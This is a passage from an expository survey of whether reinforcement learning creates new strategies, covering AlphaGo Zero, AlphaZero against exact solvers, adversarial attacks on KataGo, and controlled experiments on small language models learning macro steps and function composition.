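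The maze is a clearer case of a learned strategy that falls short. With $W = K = 15$, the trained model needs 900 steps on average. A model that used the prompt to pick the right branch would need 32, but the choices of Wei and Kim's model don't depend on the target, so no training could achieve that. A fairer comparison is with the best search that the same table of probabilities could represent. The table records which branch the model has just left, so it could contain the rule "after branch 1, try branch 2, then branch 3", and so on round the fork. That search never enters a branch twice before finding the target, and it takes 466 steps on average, about half as many as the trained model.

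The model in the theorem can't learn this rule because Wei and Kim fix its choice at the fork to be random. They note that if the model could learn that choice, it would avoid the branch it had just left and pick equally among the others. Going by their definitions, that would lower the average only to about 842 steps. The gradient is the same for every untried branch, so training never favours one order over another, even though almost any fixed order would be better than none. Random variation between attempts might break the tie in a real run, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

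## Games in which perfect play is known

In games like Connect Four, where both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck, perfect play has an exact definition. Give a finished game the value +1 if the player to move has won, −1 if that player has lost and 0 for a draw. Every earlier position $s$ then has the value

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[-v(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A perfect player always picks a move that reaches the maximum, so in a small game a computer can grade every move. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, but researchers can still train an opponent to look for a program's weaknesses.

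### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Like today's reasoning models, it started from human examples. It learned to imitate expert games, then improved through reinforcement learning by playing versions of itself. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a page about the project, puts the odds of a player choosing that move at 1 in 10,000 and quotes Lee as saying "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." It gives the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. So a rare and brilliant move doesn't by itself show play beyond human ability. Nobody knows whether move 37 was the best available, because no computer has solved Go.

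AlphaGo Zero was a cleaner experiment. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games and started from a network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. A separate program, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to explore 1,600 continuations before each move. It spends more of them on moves that look promising, and the share spent on each move gives an improved set of probabilities, $\pi$. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

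$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result, +1 or −1. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large network parameters.) The network thus learns to predict both the winner and the moves that the search favoured. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves still.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games, and tested both networks on games between professionals.

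| | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | AlphaGo Zero after 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network trained to imitate human players was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting winners, according to the paper's table of errors, although the main text reports the opposite. Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The DeepSeek team later hoped for the same when it left human reasoning traces out of R1-Zero's training.

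The comparison doesn't quite show that human examples limit how well a model can play, because the imitator had no reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master is a closer match, since it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost by 89 games to 11 to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. However, it also used hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not be why it lost.

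AlphaGo Zero's play also resembled human play more than its results might suggest. It had never seen a human game, yet it chose the professional's move about half of the time. It rediscovered standard corner sequences. After 47 hours of training it preferred one that professionals often play, and it later preferred a variation that was new to them. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

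AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it discovered the common human openings by itself.

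### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero started from random play, so its strategies came from training. It is harder to tell which of them human players already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that it used but humans might not.

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, the search produced a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. They assumed that some concept, such as gaining space, explained the choice and corresponded to a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. If $z_t^+$ is the activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same step of a rejected one, the method solves

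$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours directions that involve only a few parts of the network. Reversing the inequality finds what AlphaZero avoided.

Many of these directions fit only a single position or represent something chess players already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

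To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately than activity from human games. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes this test fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some humans may still know it.

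In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoked a pawn move and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the cover of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. Provoking such a weakness is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues thought that combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice might be new.

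Four leading players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper reports anonymous percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
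|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players' score rose from 13 of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The study had no control group and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from practice with the format. The study is good evidence that even world-class players miss some of AlphaZero's plans at first, and reasonable evidence that they can learn them from a few examples. It is too small to estimate how many such plans there are.

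We also can't tell from the study by Schut and colleagues whether AlphaZero's plans are the best ones, because the study counted AlphaZero's own move as the correct answer. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero plays differently from humans partly because it has no inherited rules of thumb and gets no extra reward for winning quickly. It sometimes chose a slow win where a human would simplify the position.

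### AlphaZero against exact solvers

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp to measure how far its play was from perfect. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

For Connect Four, each move was graded with an existing perfect solver. For Chomp, a Grundy number was calculated for each position. This is the smallest non-negative whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. A player who must move from a position with Grundy number 0 loses against perfect play, so a perfect player leaves the opponent in such a position whenever possible.

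AlphaZero did very well on square boards. In the printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the winning side makes no mistakes and follows a well-known trick. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. Nobody showed AlphaZero this trick, so it discovered a perfect strategy through self-play, at least for the positions in those games. The strategy was fairly easy to find, since the trick leaves only 81 possible positions on a 9×9 board.

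A board one column wider has no such symmetry, and a 9×10 game has about 92,000 possible positions. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's, both in full games and in positions reached by random moves. The version labeled "With solver's help" also trained on the solver's best moves.

| | AlphaZero, full games | With solver's help, full games | AlphaZero, random positions | With solver's help, random positions |
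|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

Each figure for full games comes from 60 games over three training runs. Ordinary AlphaZero made at least one mistake in every game. In Connect Four, the first mistake usually came on the first or second move of the game. In one printed game, AlphaZero opened two columns away from the centre, which turns a winning position into a losing one.

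The Connect Four figures need some care because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so a move that still wins can count as a mistake. But several columns are often equally good, which makes a match with the solver more likely. The figures for random positions rest on only 34 to 56 positions per game.

The training runs were also small, with 7,000 games for each Chomp board and 14,000 for Connect Four. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used at least 350 times as many games. A longer run might well have done better. But the version with the solver's help reached near-perfect play on Chomp with the same network and the same number of games, so neither of these prevented it. The ordinary training signal was too weak or too noisy to produce near-perfect play in that many games.

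Kong and colleagues trace part of the problem to mistakes that corrupt the training data. AlphaZero labels every position with the result of the game it came from. The label is reliable only if both players play well from that position on.

For example, the second player wins one of the printed 9×10 games, which has 23 positions. The first player had a winning position on each of its first five turns but made a decisive mistake on the fifth. If this game were training data, all five positions would get the label "loss". Three of the second player's four positions before that mistake were lost but would get the label "win". Eight of the first nine labels would therefore be wrong, and all 14 later ones would be right. Labels tend to be worst in the opening because more moves remain in which a mistake can change the winner. This fits with AlphaZero playing Chomp well only near the end. The network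 then learns wrong values for opening positions and guides the search towards bad openings, which produces more misleading games.

The paper's measure counts lost positions that the same player went on to win. These made up 14.4% of lost positions in Connect Four, but 3.1% and 4.3% on the two Chomp boards. The measure probably understates the problem because it leaves out winning positions that the player went on to lose, which account for five of the eight wrong labels in the example.

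The solver's help improved the choice of moves by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves. In effect, this trains the network to imitate a perfect player. The self-play, the search and the labels for game results did not change. In Connect Four, the share of lost positions that the player went on to win rose to 17.4%. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the version trained with the solver learned to win from the starting position but did not learn the whole game. It played all 60 games perfectly but made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions.

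### Opponents built to beat KataGo

Go is too large for a solver, but researchers can train an attacker to exploit a particular program. If the attacker wins more than it could against perfect play, the program's weakness is at least as large as the difference. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero had.

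Researchers kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a new program, the attacker, solely to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't inspect the network's parameters. An early attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points, and a simple rule against premature passing stopped this. The researchers then trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The table gives this attacker's results against the original KataGo.

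| Search steps per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move. Searching 10 million steps takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which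 is an enormous advantage. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where such a ring was forming. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 search steps. To test the limits of such defences, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions of KataGo and trained their own version through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence.

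| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

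The defences did help. New attackers generally won less often against programs that searched more. The 81% result took less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, but the attack needed much more computation when the target searched more. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a transformer. The new program reached professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too. They therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play rather than the type of network.

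### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, a program trains only on positions that it and its copies reach. Suppose a program always misplays a type of position that comes up in only one of 100,000 self-play games. Fixing this would raise its win rate against its copies by at most 0.001 percentage points. AlphaGo Zero's training adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the old one, a test that could never detect such a small gain. But an attacker that can steer every game into such a position will always win.

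An idealized form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of positions, and Go contains cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats professionals, a program trained to attack KataGo beats it, and amateurs beat the attacking program. A program trained only against copies of itself may never play an opponent that can beat it in this way.

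Positions missing from training are only part of the explanation. In the nine-round defence, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, so it saw many rings. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, then lost to the next one, whose rings differed in ways that hardly matter to a human. It seems to have learned defences against particular rings without learning in general that a ring of stones can be captured. More varied training would help only as far as the network generalizes from it.

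### What carries over to language models

AlphaGo Zero shows that reward alone can lead to strategies that humans didn't know, but it had several advantages that a language model lacks. The engineers gave it the exact rules, so its search could try out any sequence of moves and know the resulting position. Much of its strength came from that search. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, the 40-day program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A model trained by RLVR has to carry out any search in its own trace and judge for itself whether a line of work is a dead end. (Networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban have learned to plan internally, without a separate search program.)

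Search also gave AlphaGo Zero a separate target for every move, whereas GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Self-play always gave it an opponent of its own strength. One player wins even when both move at random, so it could learn from the first game. A language model with random weights would never solve a competition problem, so it needs to train on human text before it can produce its first correct answers. The original AlphaGo is a better comparison here than AlphaGo Zero because it was first trained on human games.

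The problem of misleading labels partly carries over to mathematics. A checker can grade a final answer exactly, because the grade doesn't depend on an opponent's mistakes. But if a model starts well and then makes a mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of the good start along with the mistake, much as AlphaZero's winning openings in Chomp were labeled "loss".

The gap between strong and perfect play probably carries over more fully to RLVR, which also trains a model on the situations its own attempts reach, and rewards average success on a fixed set of questions. Like KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, a high score on similar questions can't rule out a weakness that those questions rarely expose.

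The games are less useful for finding out where a language model's strategies come from. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it must have learned the mirror trick it played in Chomp through training. Researchers can rule out copying in a language model only if they know its entire training text.

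## Experiments in which everything the model saw beforehand is known

When researchers do not know what text a model was trained on, they can invent a task that exists nowhere else, or change what the model knows before reinforcement learning and measure the difference.

### Merging steps in an invented grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) had the most complete control. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they trained a small transformer from scratch on text they had generated themselves, so they knew every kind of step it had seen.

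The text comes from a made-up grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three strings of two to six letters, and no two letters share a string. For example, q can expand into nd, s into iq, and a into qs. A contraction reverses an expansion by replacing a string with its letter. The training text consists of random chains of 5 to 50 such steps, with expansions and contractions mixed.

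Abdulsalam and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model on a new task, which was to contract a word to a single target letter. For the word ndiq and the target a, a solution in single steps is:

1. ndiq → qiq, because nd contracts to q
2. qiq → qs, because iq contracts to s
3. qs → a, because qs contracts to a

The last two steps can merge into one, qiq → a. The merged step is valid because it has the same result as two valid steps, but it isn't a rule of the grammar and never appeared as a step in the training text. The paper calls this a macro contraction. Steps 1 and 2 affect separate parts of the word, so the model can also do both at once and write ndiq → qs, which is a parallel contraction. A step that is neither a rule nor a valid combination of rules, such as ndiq → b, is spurious.

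Merging steps helps the model because each attempt is limited to 256 tokens. A solution written in single steps fits within that limit at difficulty 1 but not at higher levels, since each level adds a step. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5. The reward was 1 if the model wrote a properly formatted chain that ended on the target, and 0 otherwise. It didn't depend on whether the steps followed the grammar, so a chain with spurious steps could also earn it.

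Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The token limit makes the comparison a little artificial, since the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems with long solutions if it had been allowed more tokens. But the trained model produced short solutions, which the pretrained model almost never did.

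Early successes consisted mostly of single contractions, which training first made more reliable. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single ones from about 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later still. New macros appeared fastest around iteration 10,000, but by the end most of the macros in the model's traces were shortcuts it had already used at an earlier checkpoint. As Wei and Kim expected, the limit on steps favoured short routes, much as a penalty on length does.

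A macro like qiq → a is a fixed string, so the model could have memorized the strings that earned rewards. To test whether it had, Abdulsalam and colleagues used Boolean circuits and Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion parameters. One circuit computes $g_1 = B \oplus B$ and then $g_2 = A \oplus g_1$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Simplifying one gate at a time gives $g_1 = 0$ and then $g_2 = A$. A macro goes from $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ to $A$ in one step. The researchers gave the gates meaningless names and taught the model only single-gate steps through imitation training. They then trained it with GRPO and a limit of 128 tokens.

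The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved any that exceeded it, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27 circuits that required it to save one step, 20 that required two, 6 that required three and 4 that required four, out of 40 in each group. Every success used at least one macro, and an exact algebraic check found no invalid steps. The model solved only 57 of these 160 circuits in total, which is still far from the best possible performance.

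The macros worked as general operations. Variable names were different in every problem, and the model correctly applied the two macros it had needed in training on all 42 test circuits where it used them. It also simplified $X \lor (Y \oplus Y)$ to $X$ on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required this. Like the two macros needed in training, this one removes a part that always equals 0 or 1. The model failed on all 11 circuits that called for simplifying $(X \land Y) \lor X$ to $X$, which has no such part.

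The circuit test is less informative than the grammar about where the macros came from. Qwen3-4B's training data surely covered Boolean algebra, so once the model had learned what a meaningless gate name stood for, it might have recalled the shortcut from that data.

### Composing functions

In an earlier experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as one that removes repeated neighbouring letters. The functions had names like func_16, which gave no hint of what they did. The researchers collected the model's correct solutions while it could see the definitions. They then trained it to imitate those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each name meant.

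Next, they trained copies of this model in different ways without showing the definitions again. They trained some copies on compositions such as func_2(func_16(x)). They then tested the copies on functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
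| Imitating its own correct solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for instance by dealing with only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were errors in carrying out a single function.

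A model that combined functions perfectly would still do much better. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If a model applied each function in a composition that reliably and never misread the nesting, it would get about 81% of two-function problems right and 73% of three-function ones. This is a rough estimate, because some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder.

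The origin of the skill is less certain than the improvement. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama's pretraining may already have supported composition, and a model trained on so much code had very likely seen nested functions. The first stage, imitation training on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, may even have taught the model to ignore nesting. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed.

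### What failed attempts add

The middle row of the table comes from rejection fine-tuning, in which the model makes several attempts, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Abdulsalam and colleagues also used it for comparison. In the grammar, it improved faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off while GRPO continued to improve. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts. Most of these were spurious after rejection fine-tuning, whereas GRPO increasingly favoured valid ones.

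GRPO also learns from failed attempts. The grammar experiment used groups of four attempts. If only one succeeds but all four contain the same spurious step, the success reinforces that step with a weight of 1.73 and each of the three failures discourages it with a weight of 0.58, so the effects cancel. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole successful attempt, including the spurious step.

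The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An appendix to the same paper proves that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The steps it wrongly copies from one group would balance out over many others. The gap must therefore depend on small samples or large updates, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

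### Ingredients from earlier training

Learning the rules was not enough for the grammar model to develop macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains in the pretraining text favoured contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, equal weights give the contraction a 25% chance of being next, and a contraction weight of 4 raises this to 57%. Higher weights also produce longer runs of contractions.

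Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macros, and higher weights led to more macros sooner. To separate the effect of the number of contractions from that of their order, the researchers made another text with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer in a row. A model pretrained on this text behaved much like one pretrained with a weight of 1. It had seen too few sequences in which one contraction led to the next.

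The habits a model already has can also affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical reinforcement learning to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For 25, 30, 3 and 4 with the target 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

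The researchers looked for four habits in the models' traces: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as it began to check and backtrack more, while Llama hardly ever did either.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the difference. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, then trained Llama to imitate them before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. When they contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

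Priming with empty traces, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%, so the extra length wasn't what helped. Priming with solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. A possible explanation is that the examples mainly give the model habits to try, and reinforcement learning can then favour the attempts in which those habits lead to a right answer. However, the wrong solutions came from a much stronger model, and many of their individual calculations may have been correct.

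Priming used Countdown examples, and the habits might have helped only on that puzzle, so Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama more pretraining on general mathematical web text, selected and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning on Countdown. These experiments show that the habits help a lot. Gandhi and colleagues call them necessary for this kind of improvement, which is a bit strong because the unprimed Llama still reached 30%.

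A model also needs the basic skills specific to a task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model both the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then trained it with reinforcement learning on strings alone. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had the same practice in composing string functions but had not been taught the basics of Countdown failed completely.

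### First successes

These ingredients help only if the model sometimes combines them successfully. The proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues showed how training can stall without easy problems, and similar stalling occurs in experiments with language models. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested compositions of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. With supervised training on compositions first, the model started reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached about 50%, using half as many training tokens in total.

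In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each.

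GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, because every attempt got the same score. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They continued from this partly trained model and went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then accuracy rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

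During the long plateau, GRPO could have had a few successes to reinforce long before accuracy visibly improved. Each training step contained 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about three successes every four steps.

Partial credit also provides more information than a plain outcome reward, so this isn't an example of discovery from right answers alone. Training with partial credit failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model earned slightly more partial credit but never produced a fully correct program.

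Easier puzzles can replace partial credit if they are closely enough related to the hard target puzzles. After a model had practised on basic puzzles, Sun and colleagues trained one copy of it on pattern-matching puzzles and another on similarly difficult puzzles about comparing numbers. The pattern-matching copy, which had practised something the target puzzles required, went on to almost master them, while the other copy's score stayed low.

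The studies disagree about whether a model must practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics study by several of the same researchers, models often got more than 69% right on each of two separate skills but almost always failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because training had included no combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

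But Sun and colleagues found an exception when they trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it on features such as gravity and moving walls separately. The model then solved 60–70% of problems on some combinations of two features, compared with almost none before training. They suggest that a program can combine two features by joining pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new plan.

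The structure of a combination also affects how easily a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the expressions a model used to solve Countdown. The model learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b) \times (c+d)$ before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions like $a - (b \times (c + d))$, where most of the operations are on the right. It also succeeded with expression shapes absent from training.

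### Reinforcement learning with and without imitation first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested reinforcement learning without the usual imitation stage. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning, and had others imitate one worked solution per question before reinforcement learning.

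For a copy of the model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to 18%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) also rose substantially. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

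In the usual sequence, with imitation first, imitation greatly raised pass@32. Reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly, while pass@1 kept rising. Bansal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly refines what the model knows in this case, because the model already saw solutions to the same questions during imitation. They conclude that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve, and that the narrowing reported elsewhere comes from the imitation stage.

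That conclusion is only partly convincing. Both routes ended with similar pass@32 on GSM8K, so they differ mainly in which stage produced the increase. When the researchers used all of the roughly 23 worked solutions available per question, imitation alone gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning alone. Also, 32 attempts are few for measuring coverage, and the reported results leave out some runs from early copies that failed to improve. Still, the experiment clearly shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's range.

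Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder competition problems, where the gain from reinforcement learning again depended on what the pretraining text contained. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, increased the gain substantially. Making the model four times larger improved its accuracy before reinforcement learning but hardly changed the gain.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that reinforcement learning generalizes well after imitation training on basic skills but poorly after imitation training on entire reasoning traces. This would reconcile the results on string functions with those of Bansal and colleagues, since a model that has practised only the basic skills can still improve by learning to combine them.

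In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give the strongest evidence against the idea that models learn new strategies from reward alone. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar number system. In ordinary numbers, one type would be "start with 2, add 3 and multiply by 4". The other type gives the result, 20, and asks for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first type and working backwards suits the second, though either method can solve both.

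Through imitation, some copies of the model learned only the forward method or only the backward method, and others learned both but used one or the other at random. All scored about 80% on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the copies that had learned both methods used the suitable one for each puzzle and got at least 95% right. The forward-only copies levelled off at about 60%, and the backward-only copies at about 50%. No copy developed a method it hadn't learned beforehand.

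This disagreement is partly about words, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe getting better at long chains of steps as improving an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call a similar change a new skill. But the failure to find the other method is a real difference from the grammar experiment. The training runs may have been too short, as they lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas macros in the grammar took about 5,000 iterations to start spreading. Imitation training also went through its 2,048 examples 20 times, which may have made any other method too rare to appear. A longer run that started from less intensive imitation could test both explanations.

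### Does combining known steps count as discovery?

By the definition used so far, the grammar model's solutions count as new, even though it already knew their parts. The model almost never solved the hardest problems before reinforcement learning, and it learned to solve them with steps that were absent from its training text. Mathematical proofs also combine inferences that mathematicians already accept, so a definition that excluded combinations would exclude nearly every new theorem.

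However, a definition based only on rarity is too generous in another way. The earlier example of 20 correct choices in a row would count as a new strategy, although training only made each choice more reliable without changing the method. To call the result a new strategy, researchers need to examine how the model solves the problem as well as how often.

The macro contractions pass this test, because the model began to write a kind of step that it had never seen. The invention is modest, though, since anyone who knows the rules can work out that qiq contracts to a. The string functions are weaker evidence, because the model had not composed functions on that task before but had probably seen composition in its training text. Manufactoria's programming language was new, but a program that searches for a pattern is a standard example in computer science. Sun and colleagues argue that the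 puzzles require unusual strategies because the factories have so few kinds of parts, but the model may already have had the basic idea and learned how to express it in the new language.

These experiments show models discovering ways to combine familiar steps, but the models mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of idea. After reinforcement learning, accuracy in *OMEGA* remained near zero in most settings that required a new solution strategy. In the bouncing-ball experiment, it was near zero on special cases such as perfectly repeating paths, which Sun and colleagues think require finding a new regularity. The models were small and the training runs short, so these failures don't establish a limit for larger models or longer runs.

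## Comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning

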